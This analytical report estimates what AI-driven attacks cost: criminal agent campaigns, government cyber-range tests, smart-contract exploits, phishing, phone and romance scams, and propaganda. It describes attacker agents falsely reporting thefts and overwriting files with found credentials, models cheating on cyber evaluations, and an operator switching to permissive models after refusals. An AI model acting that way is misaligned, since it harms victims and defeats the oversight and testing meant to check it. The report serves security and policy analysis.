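The third operator's agents received 292 objectives and an instruction to send any USDT, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, to the operator's wallet. They worked for four days without further prompting, exchanging 400,791 messages and recording 230 findings, but the wallet stayed empty. Some agents had reported successful thefts because a website's software returned a positive response to their request, even though no money had moved.

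Antipov reports that the campaign used 167.5 million tokens but doesn't give a cost. At 2 to 4 cents per million, those tokens would cost $3 to $7, or one to two cents per objective. The count looks low, because it averages only about 420 tokens per message and agents usually reread far more than that. It may leave out cached input. Even if the true count were a hundred times higher, the operator would have spent no more than about $700 at those prices.

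At these costs, an attacker can fail almost every time and still profit. One wallet the agents tried to break into held about $600,000. If that wallet had been the only possible source of income and the whole campaign had cost $6, the operator would have broken even by emptying it in one of every 100,000 campaigns. At $700 per campaign, the break-even rate would have been about one in 860. These figures exclude the cost of the server, the operator's time and laundering the money.

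The campaign also did damage that the operator's earnings don't reflect. While looking for a way into that wallet, the agents found exposed cloud credentials and used them to overwrite files at a service that distributes iPhone apps. An attacker with that access could have replaced genuine apps with altered ones. The owners restored the original file, and the researchers recorded no theft.

### The same campaigns at frontier prices

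A frontier model from late 2026 could probably have done the same work, but at a much higher price. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $0.40 per million tokens for cached input and $8 for uncached input. The table shows what all three campaigns would have cost at each rate, counting every token as that kind of input.

| Campaign | Tokens | Estimated cost | All cached, on Astra | All uncached, on Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
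| Certificates | 36 billion | $700–1,500 | $14,400 | $288,000 |
| Per usable certificate | | $233–500 | $4,800 | $96,000 |
| Game accounts | about 9 billion | $180–360 | $3,600 | $72,000 |
| Per working account | | 3–6 cents | 60 cents | $12 |
| Cryptocurrency | 167.5 million | $3–7 | $67 | $1,340 |

The token count for the game account campaign is its cost divided by the certificate campaign's price per token, so the estimate is reliable only if both operators paid about the same rate.

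The true cost on Astra would fall between the last two columns. Assuming the same mix of cached input, new input and output as worked out above for DeepSeek, the certificate campaign would have cost roughly $30,000 to $90,000. The game accounts would have cost about a quarter of that, or $1 to $4 per account.

Antipov gives no resale values, so the table shows only how much each item would have had to sell for to cover its token cost. A signing service can use one certificate for many customers' apps, so each certificate may have earned back $233 to $500, but is very unlikely to have earned back $10,000 or more. The game accounts could well have covered a cost of about a dollar each, but at $12 each the operator would have needed buyers willing to pay that much for accounts they might soon lose. The cryptocurrency campaign would have lost money at any token price above zero.

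This comparison is somewhat unfair to Astra, because a stronger model might have needed fewer tokens, as GPT-6 Astra did in MindStudio's coding comparison. But even with every token cached, GPT-6.2 Astra would have had to use only a tenth to a twentieth as many tokens to match the actual cost of the certificate campaign. It might also have checked whether a transfer had really gone through, which would have spared the third operator false reports but not necessarily made any money.

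So if the certificate campaign made a profit, it was probably only because the models were cheap. The same may be true of the game account campaign. Inference was likely a large share of each campaign's costs up to the theft, because the software was free and the operators did so little themselves.

Another tenfold fall in prices would save the certificate operator at most $1,350, and it would not make any more of the stolen certificates work. The operator could attack ten times as many targets for the same money, but there may not be a hundred certificate services worth attacking. An attacker who will take anything of value from any poorly secured website has many more targets to spend the savings on. Gibson describes most of the campaigns in the databases as opportunistic in this way.

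### The operator who changed models

Refusals were another reason, besides price, to choose a cheap model. Three of the ten installations had American models configured, and Check Point saw safeguards trigger with only one of those models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. After the refusals, the operator switched to more permissive Chinese models.

The FBI attributes DeepSeek Flash's popularity on attackers' consoles to its balance of capabilities, low cost and lack of visible guardrails. Many operators may also have simply picked the models they already knew, since ARTEX began as a Chinese tool and 80% of the consoles whose language Intezer could identify had a Chinese interface.

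Criminals seem to have had less choice earlier in the year. Check Point Research's *AI threat landscape digest January February 2026* concluded that commercial models were still the productive option, even for people with openly malicious aims. By October, this operator could replace one of Anthropic's models and carry on. The refusals may still have limited what the operator could do, since Opus 5.5 might have broken into more systems or wasted fewer tokens. We can't tell from one operator's records, because the two sets of models never attempted the same targets under the same conditions.

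## Tests of what it costs to find flaws and break into networks

The ARTEX operators attacked different targets with different models, so their records can't show how much a cheaper or better model would have changed the result. Controlled tests can measure this effect because the testers give every model the same target and can include failed runs in the total cost.

### A company network for $168

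The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into without human help. Its hardest so far is Zero Energy, which imitates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months on it and worked with the security firm SpecterOps (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Earlier ranges contained a weak route that the designers had planted for the model to find. Zero Energy had no planted route and had stronger security controls, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

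Three OpenAI models attempted it:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra had no failed runs to add to its $168. An infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra, and counting that run as a full-price failure would raise that model's cost per success to about $468. The median is a better guide to what an attacker would pay than GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which headlines led with. That run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

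The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect public use, as the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the other limits. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the designers had intended. The models had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold.

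So $168 is the price of taking over an unmonitored network from the inside. Getting inside costs extra, and much of that cost may not be inference. The next version of the range will test starting from outside and starting from inside separately. The institute also calls the result a floor on the models' ability, since passing one range doesn't show how much more they could do.

### How much of the saving came from cheaper tokens

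An attack can become cheaper because a provider charges less per token, or because a better model needs fewer tokens or succeeds where an older one failed.

Within the limits of the test, GPT-6 Astra broke in every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, though Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much. The improvement therefore came entirely from ability, not from lower prices. Thesis9 notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

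Between the two Astra models, the median cost fell by 61%. OpenAI charges 20% less for input and output on the newer model and 60% less for cached input, so the effect of price depends on how much of the input came from the cache. If the institute costed the runs at list prices, the possibilities are:

| Mix of tokens | $429 after the price cuts alone | Further cut in tokens needed to reach $168 |
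|---|---|---|
| No cached input | $343 | 51% |
| Same mix as Willison's coding session | $224 | 25% |
| Nothing but cached input | $172 | 2% |

The middle row is probably the closest, because an agent that works for 15 hours rereads its own record many times. If so, cheaper tokens account for well over half of the saving. The newer model also finished in 64% less time, which could mean it used far fewer tokens or just ran faster.

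The institute also measures a model's time horizon, which doesn't depend on price. This is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model can complete with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute's February 2026 estimate that the horizon at 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. At that pace, models could handle tasks almost six times as long after a year, with the same token limit. Newer models have exceeded that trend.

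Price and ability are hard to separate completely, because an attacker can spend the savings from cheaper tokens on more attempts. The AI Security Institute has found that raising the cap on an agent's computing changes how difficult a task it can solve. Wei's *The “Bubble” of Risk* describes a Princeton experiment in which researchers used eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, costing less than $36, to raise an agent's success rate on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40% over its starting level. They used fairly simple methods, such as repeating a task or revising the instructions after a failure. If chip time became cheaper, the same $36 would pay for more of this work.

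### Smart contracts, where the test counts the money

Breaking into a simulated company earns nothing, so Zero Energy can't show whether an attack would be profitable. A December 2025 study by Xiao, Killian and colleagues, from research programmes run by Anthropic and the training organisation MATS, comes closer. It tested agents on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money automatically. The code is public, and a flaw can let a thief withdraw cryptocurrency directly. The researchers ran every attack on a simulated copy of a blockchain and measured the takings in dollars.

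The researchers tested ten models on 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. With eight tries at each contract, the models together exploited 207. Some of the models could have been trained on accounts of these thefts, so the researchers also looked only at thefts after the models' training data ended. Of those contracts, the three best models exploited 56%, for up to $4.6 million. A year earlier, agents had exploited 2%, for about $5,000. Two contracts supplied 92% of the $4.6 million.

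All of these contracts had a flaw that someone had already found. A real attacker also has to pay to search contracts that turn out to have none. To include that cost, the researchers ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. It found two flaws worth $3,694 in total. The tokens for all 2,849 runs cost $3,476.

Each run cost $1.22 on average and each success brought in $1,847, so the break-even success rate was one in about 1,510. GPT-5 succeeded once in about 1,425 runs and made a profit of $218 before labor, transaction fees and cash-out costs.

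A real thief might well have lost money, because other people were looking at the same contracts. An anonymous rescuer recovered the funds at risk from the first flaw and returned them to their owners. A real attacker exploited the second flaw four days after the agent found it and took about $1,000. The scan's margin was only $218, so losing the money from either flaw to a rival would have made the whole scan unprofitable.

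The table shows how cheaper tokens and a better model would each change that result. The last row assumes that the extra flaws exist and are worth as much as the first two.

| Scenario | Token bill | Flaws found | Cost per flaw | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | $3,476 | 2 | $1,738 | $218 |
| Tokens five times cheaper | $695 | 2 | $348 | $2,999 |
| Tokens ten times cheaper | $348 | 2 | $174 | $3,346 |
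| Same prices, model finds twice as many | $3,476 | 4 | $869 | $3,912 |

Inference was the only cost in the study, so a tenfold fall in token prices raises profit fifteenfold. But even free tokens could not raise profit above $3,694, because the amount of money in the contracts would not change. A better model can exceed that limit by finding flaws that GPT-5 missed.

Cheaper tokens also make smaller targets worth attacking. The researchers had left out about 20,650 contracts because traders had less than $1,000 at stake in each. Searching those contracts would almost certainly lose money at $1,738 per flaw, but some would be profitable for a thief at $174.

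Xiao and colleagues also counted tokens instead of dollars, to measure ability separately from price. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70.2%. They conclude that an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many exploits as six months earlier for the same computing budget.

That conclusion is too strong for an attacker who doesn't know which contracts are flawed. The 70.2% applies only to successful runs, and almost all the cost of scanning new contracts came from failed ones. At the average cost per run, making the two successful runs 70% shorter would have saved less than $2 out of $3,476. A better model would lower costs mainly by finding more flaws or giving up sooner on sound contracts. An attacker could also screen contracts more carefully before running the model on them, which is why Xiao and colleagues treat their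 cost per flaw as a rough upper bound.

### One browser flaw, from $350 to $4

In *The falling cost of a hack*, Xint, a company that sells software for finding security flaws, reports a much steeper fall, though for a single bug. It had seven commercially available models look for a critical flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The flaw was not in the models' training data. The best early model used $350 of inference over 25 hours without finding it. A model found it for $43 in July 2026, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint gives two dates for the failed attempt, May and eight months before the $4.24 run, so the speed of the fall is uncertain.

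Cheaper tokens probably explain little of the drop in total cost. The failed run cost $14 an hour and the September run almost $20 an hour, but the running time fell by a factor of 115. The later model seems to have found the flaw much more directly.

The $4.24 is also less than a real attacker would expect to pay. Xint already knew the flaw was there, whereas an attacker has to pay to search code with nothing to find, as in the smart-contract scan, and then turn any flaw into a working attack. Xint also benefits if potential customers believe hacking is getting cheap.

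### The price of matching an older model at hacking

The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how the price changes when hacking ability stays the same, which none of the tests above does, though it covers only a few pairs of models. It matched two open-weight models with closed models that had performed about as well some months earlier, and compared their costs at advertised prices.

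| Test | Older closed model | Newer open-weight model | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 | 2.5-fold |
| Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5, $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, $0.28 | 45-fold |
| Network attack, per run | Claude Opus 4.5, $85 | GLM-5.2, $46 | 1.8-fold |

The short tasks test one skill at a time, such as finding a flaw in a web application. The costs cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so they leave out failures and probably overrepresent easier tasks. The network attack took place on an earlier range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and about 20 machines. The institute estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

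DeepSeek V4-Pro's large saving didn't carry over to the network. A run cost only $1.19, but the model got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model even at release. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 about seven months later, for a little over half the price. That is roughly a threefold fall in price per year, well below the 5-fold to 10-fold that Gundlach and colleagues found on exams and coding tests. This estimate rests on only one pair of models, and the institute treats its range comparisons as weaker evidence than the short tasks.

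A model that gets as far as an older one may still fail to finish the attack. In earlier tests by the AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. At GPT-5.5's rate, an attacker would pay for more than three runs, on average, to get one finished attack.

### What $168 becomes in a year

If the cost of beating Zero Energy falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year, $168 becomes $17 to $34 after one year and roughly $2 to $7 after two. At the threefold rate from the GLM-5.2 comparison, the cost would still be about $60 after one year. Gundlach and colleagues priced whole benchmark runs, so the faster projection already allows for models that use fewer tokens. Multiplying it by the 3.4-fold gain from the smart-contract study would count the drop in token use twice.

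How much a fall in inference prices would help an attacker depends on the attacker's other costs. Suppose a gang makes $50,000 from each network it breaks into, after cash-out costs. If its only expense were $168 of inference per attempt, it would break even with one success in about 300 attempts, and a tenfold price fall would change that to one in about 3,000. But if each attempt also costs $500 for initial access and an operator's time, the same price fall only changes the break-even rate from one in 75 to one in 97.

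As with the smart contracts, the price fall matters most for victims who were previously too poor to be worth attacking. Spending $168 to break into a network that yields $100 would lose money, but at $17 the attack could be worth trying, provided that the foothold costs almost nothing and the operator doesn't have to supervise.

### Why the trend may not hold for real networks

The 5-fold to 10-fold rate comes from tests whose questions stay the same, but real targets change. Once a software maker fixes a flaw, the cost of finding it with a model no longer matters. Defenders can also use the same models to look for flaws first.

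Wei separates environments in which an agent's actions have lasting effects from those in which they don't, and cheap retries work better in the second kind. An attacker with a copy of some source code, or a simulated blockchain, can try a thousand times without anyone noticing. On a live network, a failed attempt may lock an account or alert a security team. Cheaper tokens should therefore help attackers more with finding flaws than with breaking into a defended company.

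So far there is little sign that better models are harder to detect. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on a series of individual hacking challenges. Astra's success rate was 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On evasion, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for Sol. Irregular judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although the model had no success against fully hardened targets. Zero Energy had no security team to evade, so a run against a watched network could cost more than $168 or fail regardless of budget.

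Cheating can also make success rates on tests too high. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that passes by exploiting a weakness in the test has not shown that it could successfully attack a real target.

Finally, the $168 doesn't cover getting a model with its safeguards off. OpenAI offers a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals, but only to security users it has approved, and it monitors what they do. A criminal would have to get past those controls or wait for an equally capable open-weight model.

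## Phishing and scam conversations

A fraudster has to get a person to click a link, reveal a password or send money. A model can attempt this through one email, a phone call or weeks of chat. An email takes fewer than a thousand tokens to write, while a long romance scam can take millions, so falling token prices matter far more for romance scams.

### What a personalised email costs

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into clicking a malicious link or giving up a password, and spear-phishing emails are tailored to the recipient. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had five models write about 18,000 spear-phishing emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people, at a reported cost of $0.002 to $0.004 each. A tenfold fall in token prices would save less than half a cent per email.

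The range looks too low for at least one of the models. GPT-4 used an average of 553 input tokens and 208 output tokens per email, which comes to 1.2 cents at the researchers' quoted prices of $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Reading a target's posts probably costs extra, since 553 tokens is too few to include many of them. But prices have since fallen by much more than this error. On GPT-6 Luna the same tokens cost 0.016 cents, so a million emails cost about $160, and another tenfold price drop would save about $140.

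Researching the target costs more than writing to them. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) used open-weight models to read web pages about each person, summarise them and write an email. For 4,010 people, web searches cost $20 and renting a graphics chip cost an estimated $100, for a total of about 3 cents per email. If the price of chip time fell by 90%, the campaign would cost $30 instead of $120, and search fees would make up two-thirds of that.

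In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues paid about 4 cents per email for similar work with commercial models. They add a cent for web domains, because spam filters block a domain that sends too much email. That cent is now about 60 times the price of writing the message with GPT-6 Luna.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that cheap generation weakens the trade-off between the quantity and quality of lures. This helps fraudsters only if personalised emails work better than the generic ones they replace.

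### Where "54% against 12%" comes from

Security companies often claim that AI phishing is more than four times as effective as ordinary phishing. Adaptive Security's *Spear Phishing Trends 2026* (2026) gives click rates of 54% for AI-generated lures and 12% for human-written ones. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, presents the same two numbers as an industry finding. Both numbers match the trial by Heiding and colleagues and very probably come from it.

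That trial had 101 participants, most of them connected to universities, who had signed up for a $5 gift card and expected marketing emails. The researchers divided them into four groups of about 25. In the control group, which received ordinary spam, three people (12%) clicked. In each of the other groups, 13 or 14 people clicked. The rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails by AI and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked and sometimes edited.

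Adaptive Security misstates what the 12% measures. People wrote the experts' emails too, and those did exactly as well as the AI's. The control email was also an odd benchmark, because the researchers took spam from their own inboxes and toned it down until email programs stopped blocking it. With groups this small, the true click rate for AI could be more than 20 percentage points above or below the rate for experts.

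The numbers also come from emails sent in 2024. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues) appeared in a journal in June 2026, but its AI-written emails came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models had improved by the time it was published. In an earlier trial with 112 people, described in *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, GPT-4's emails got 37% of recipients to click, and emails written using an expert method got 74%.

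### A larger trial, with lower click rates

Czybik and colleagues tested personalised phishing on 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its regular security training:

| Email | Sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by hand | 100 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |

The paper's headline is that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. But the researchers could only personalise emails to people with some public information online, while most of the generic emails went to people with none. These people may simply click less. The researchers did send generic emails to about 600 people who had public information, which allows a fairer comparison:

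| Public information about recipient | Personalised by AI | Generic, by AI | Generic, by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | – | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Averaged over the first three rows, the click rate for personalised AI emails was about 50% higher than for the generic AI email and about double that for the human one. Each generic figure in those rows comes from only about 100 people, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Personalising hardly helped with people who had a lot of public information. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased more and kept fewer specific details when they had more material.

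Real attacks could do better than this, because the university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming and the researchers used fairly small models that run on one graphics chip. They could also do worse, because the university had told its spam filter to let the emails through. In a separate check, the filter and the university's other defences flagged only one of 3,949 emails, although a filter could have caught the campaign once someone noticed that it kept reusing the same sender names. Click rates also vary a lot between organisations. Czybik and colleagues cite another large trial, of generic AI phishing, in which more than 30% of recipients clicked.

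A senior security researcher who spent seven minutes on each email still wrote much better lures than the AI did. Heiding and colleagues assume a low-paid scammer earns $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage. At that rate, the researcher's emails would cost 64 cents each, or $2.64 per click, compared with 30 cents per click for the AI's. An attacker with unlimited targets would choose the AI, but one with a short list of valuable targets might pay $61 more per 100 emails to get 14 more clicks. Free tokens would barely change that choice, since the AI emails cost only $3 per 100. A model that wrote as well as the researcher would remove the reason to pay a person.

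Other studies ask people to judge emails instead of measuring whether they click. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had 70 people rate how suspicious emails looked on a scale of 1 to 5. AI-written spear phishing averaged 2.75, and real spear phishing from a reporting database averaged 4.44. The people who rated the AI emails found genuine office emails slightly more suspicious, at 3.11. But the raters were not the emails' targets, so they couldn't spot wrong details about their own lives, as a target might. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), which also studies people's judgements, cautions researchers to keep such measures separate from behaviour in the field.

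### How much of the profit comes from cheap tokens

Heiding and colleagues also claim that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Their model of the expected profit from one email is, in simplified form:

profit = p · q · m − w · t − C

Here p is the chance that the recipient clicks, q is the chance that a click leads to money, m is the payoff, w is the scammer's hourly wage, t is the time spent per email, and C is the cost of computing and domains. The value of p comes from the trial, and m is $136, an industry estimate. The researchers had no data on q for phishing, so they used conversion rates from legitimate online marketing: 0.6% (low), 2.35% (median) and 7.9% (high).

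The model assumes 30 minutes of work for an expert's email and one minute for an AI email, even a fully automated one. The table shows their results at US wages, plus what the AI scammer would earn if the 4 cents of inference were free:

| Clicks that lead to money | Human expert, per hour | AI, per hour | AI with free inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −$33.70 | −$11.20 | −$8.80 |
| 2.35% | −$31.10 | $65.70 | $68.10 |
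| 7.9% | −$22.90 | $309.60 | $312.00 |

Free inference would increase a scammer's profit by $2.40 an hour, while moving from the low conversion rate to the high one would increase it by $321. A scammer who loses money at the low rate would still lose money with free inference.

The gap reaches 50-fold only at Russian wages and the highest conversion rate, where the expert earns $6.10 an hour and the AI user $338.60. In every other case the expert loses money, so a ratio is meaningless. Even where the expert profits, the AI user makes only 1.8 times as much per email ($5.64 against $3.08), and the rest of the gap comes from handling 60 emails an hour instead of two. Most of the gain therefore comes from saving labour, and the scammer already gets nearly all of it at 2024 token prices.

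The researchers also estimate that building such a system costs $16,120 in labor. At Russian wages, the scammer would have to email 2,859 people to recover that cost at the high conversion rate and 54,123 at the low one. Free inference would reduce those numbers to about 2,840 and 47,700.

All of this depends on the guess about q. At the median rate, an AI email brings in $1.72 on average. The spam campaign Herley cites brought in $0.000008 per email, about 200,000 times less, though its emails were generic and had to get past spam filters. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge leaving out the time it takes to turn a click into money, so their profit estimates are probably too high. They also expect large profits to shrink as people and companies adapt.

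### Phone calls

An automated phone scam needs several models to recognise the victim's speech, decide what to reply and speak the answer. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested a system called ViKing on 240 paid participants who played secretaries at an invented company. ViKing called each participant three times, and in one of those calls it tried to get confidential information such as a password. It got the information from 52% of all participants, from 77% of those who had received no warning about sensitive information, and from 33% of those who had heard that phone scammers had already targeted the company.

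The participants were giving away made-up data, so they had less reason to be careful than a real employee. The study also had no human callers for comparison. Most participants said afterwards that they had realised they were talking to an AI, either immediately or after a few exchanges.

The bill for all 720 calls, without tests and failed calls, shows how little of the cost was text tokens:

| Service | Total | Per call | Share |
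|---|---|---|---|
| Speech synthesis | $287.26 | 39.9 cents | 68% |
| Phone line | $95.49 | 13.3 cents | 23% |
| Language model (GPT-4 Turbo) | $33.41 | 4.6 cents | 8% |
| Speech recognition | $5.79 | 0.8 cents | 1% |

If text tokens alone became ten times cheaper, a call would cost about 7% less. If the prices of speech synthesis and recognition, which also run on trained models, fell tenfold too, the saving would be about 70%.

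The scam calls were shorter than the others and cost about 39 cents each. The strongest warning to participants more than doubled the attacker's cost per success, from 50 cents to $1.16.

In 2024, a person in a low-wage country could have made these calls for less than the 39 cents the software cost. An average scam call lasted 109 seconds, which is worth 17 cents of a caller's time at the Russian wage and $1.05 at the US average, not counting the phone line or the gaps between calls. Because the software was not clearly cheaper than low-wage labour, the price of speech models matters more for phone fraud than the price of text does for email.

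Text tokens can make up more of the cost when the agent also has to use a website during the call. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) reports an average cost of under 75 cents per successful scam and a success rate of 36%. For a bank-transfer scam, most of the cost was text tokens, because the model had to read the bank website's code. Many of the failures came from misheard passwords or trouble with the website, so the 36% success rate reflects the software's reliability more than its ability to persuade people.

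### Weeks of conversation

Romance-baiting scams take far more labour. A scammer befriends or courts someone online for weeks or months, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations. Most were trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to run scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and built trust by text. The other 13% managed the operation, took the victims' money and laundered it.

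All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in messages to translate them, polish the tone or draft replies. None reported that software had taken over the whole trust-building stage. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than a model.

The researchers then tested whether a model could do that work. Twenty-two volunteers, mostly from a university community, chatted with two partners for a week without knowing that one was an AI running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46%), and the human partners persuaded four (18%). Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

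Professional scammers might have done better than these human partners, who were university recruits with six hours of training. The requests also differed, since the AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app. The volunteers had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the trial couldn't show whether the AI would keep a stranger's attention. The trial does suggest that a 2025 model could hold a friendly conversation for a week without most people realizing it was an AI.

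Gressel and colleagues don't give a cost per conversation, but we can estimate it roughly. Suppose the model sends 40 replies a day for 60 days. For each reply, it reads 5,000 tokens of instructions, summaries and recent messages, and writes 40 tokens. That is 12 million input tokens and 96,000 output tokens per victim. The last column assumes one worker can handle 20 victims at once, which is cautious, since the researchers say workers manage dozens of chats.

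| Model | One victim | 20 victims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | $366 | $7,315 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | $16 | $319 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | $100 | $1,997 |
| GPT-6 Luna (2026) | $1.25 | $25 |

The estimate leaves out caching, which would lower the cost, and hidden reasoning tokens, which would raise it. It still suggests why the insiders' answer may be out of date. When they gave it, replacing a worker for two months could plausibly have cost hundreds of dollars in tokens. A small model now costs about $25, which is probably less than a gang spends on housing, feeding and guarding someone for that long. A model that cheap has not been tested on keeping up the deception for two months, but friendly small talk is not demanding.

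Cheaper conversations would also change which people scammers keep talking to. Gressel and colleagues found that workers filter their targets early, much as the email scammers Herley described do, and drop people who seem poor, sceptical or slow to reply. If a gang keeps $10,000 from each successful scam and pays only for tokens, it breaks even with one success in 27 conversations at GPT-4's 2023 prices and one in about 8,000 at GPT-6 Luna's. At Luna's prices, the gang could afford to keep talking to almost anyone who answered.

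Other costs would then set the limit. The insiders said an identity for a dating or social media profile costs $70 to $100. Spread over 20 victims, that is $3.50 to $5 each, or three or four times what the tokens cost on GPT-6 Luna. Another tenfold fall in token prices would save about $1.12 per victim.

People also still get victims to pay. Once a victim trusts the scammer, the chat worker hands the conversation to a senior specialist, who responds to doubts, runs the fake investment site and keeps the victim paying. Insiders consistently said this stage was too important to leave to software, and Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep doing it. If models replaced all the chat workers in the 300-person division, about 39 people would be left to handle all the victims the models delivered. A gang could train more specialists, but cheaper tokens wouldn't increase their number.

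Laundering seems to be less of a bottleneck here than Herley found for stolen bank passwords. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. The estimates don't show what laundering costs or how much more criminals could launder.

### What loss figures can say about AI

The $75 billion also shows how profitable these scams were when people handled the conversations. A higher total in a later year could come from AI, but it could also come from more workers, more victims or higher cryptocurrency prices.

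Complaint counts have the same problem. Heiding and colleagues cite FBI figures showing that phishing reports rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023. But ChatGPT only came out in late 2022, so for most of that period criminals had no comparable tool.

AI's share of the losses is also hard to isolate, because victims usually can't tell who or what wrote to them. Chen and colleagues cite $10.3 million in reported losses in 2025 from phishing that involved language models, and an industry estimate that 82.6% of phishing emails show signs of AI use. If that estimate is even roughly right, the $10.3 million is probably too low because people rarely identify AI in fraud reports, and the true figure could be many times larger. But signs of AI use are weak evidence that AI increased losses, since a scammer who uses a model to correct spelling may steal no more than before.

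Victims' losses also differ from what criminals earn. Adaptive Security quotes an IBM average of $4.8 million per phishing-related incident, but this is the victim's cost, which can include repairs and lost business.

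## Influence campaigns and the price of fake accounts

A government or private client pays for an influence campaign, hoping to change opinions, or at least what people talk about. The readers themselves rarely pay, so the campaign has no gain per victim to set against its costs. Cheaper tokens reduce what the campaign spends on writing, but it still has to get people to read the result.

### What propaganda cost to write in 2023

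Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, compared two ways of producing short social media posts: paying people to write them, and paying people to check drafts from a language model. The wages and workloads come from press reports on Russian operations, chiefly the Internet Research Agency, which ran a large Twitter campaign in 2016. The calculation has five variables:

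- w, a worker's hourly wage, from $1.41 to $9.53
- L, the number of posts a worker writes per hour, from 5 to 25
- α, how many times faster a worker can generate and check a draft than write a post, from 2 to 10
- p, the share of drafts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit
- IC, the inference cost of one draft, from 0.06 to 2.4 cents

A post written by hand costs w/L, or 44 cents on average. Using a language model is cheaper when

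(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

Inference costs so little compared with wages that this is roughly α > 1/p. If checking a draft is four times as fast as writing a post, the language model saves money when more than a quarter of its drafts are usable. Across the full range of assumptions, the average break-even point is also about 25%, with a 95% interval of 12% to 51%.

If 75% of drafts are usable, an operator saves about $3 million on 10 million posts, or roughly two-thirds of the writing cost. The interval for that saving is wide, from $430,000 to $9.4 million, because Musser had only a few reports on wages and output. None of the main results depends much on the price of inference.

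Musser also estimated how much a provider could raise propagandists' costs by banning them. Each ban takes up half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, which costs $6.84 on average. If the propagandist's only alternative is writing by hand, the provider has to catch about 4% of drafts before the propagandist gives up on a language model whose drafts are usable 75% of the time.

An open-weight alternative makes the operator leave much sooner. Let P be the cost of a ban, λ the chance that a draft triggers one, and p₁ and p₂ the usable shares for the monitored and open-weight models. The operator stays with the monitored one only while

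Pλ < (w/(αL) + IC) · (p₁ − p₂)/p₂

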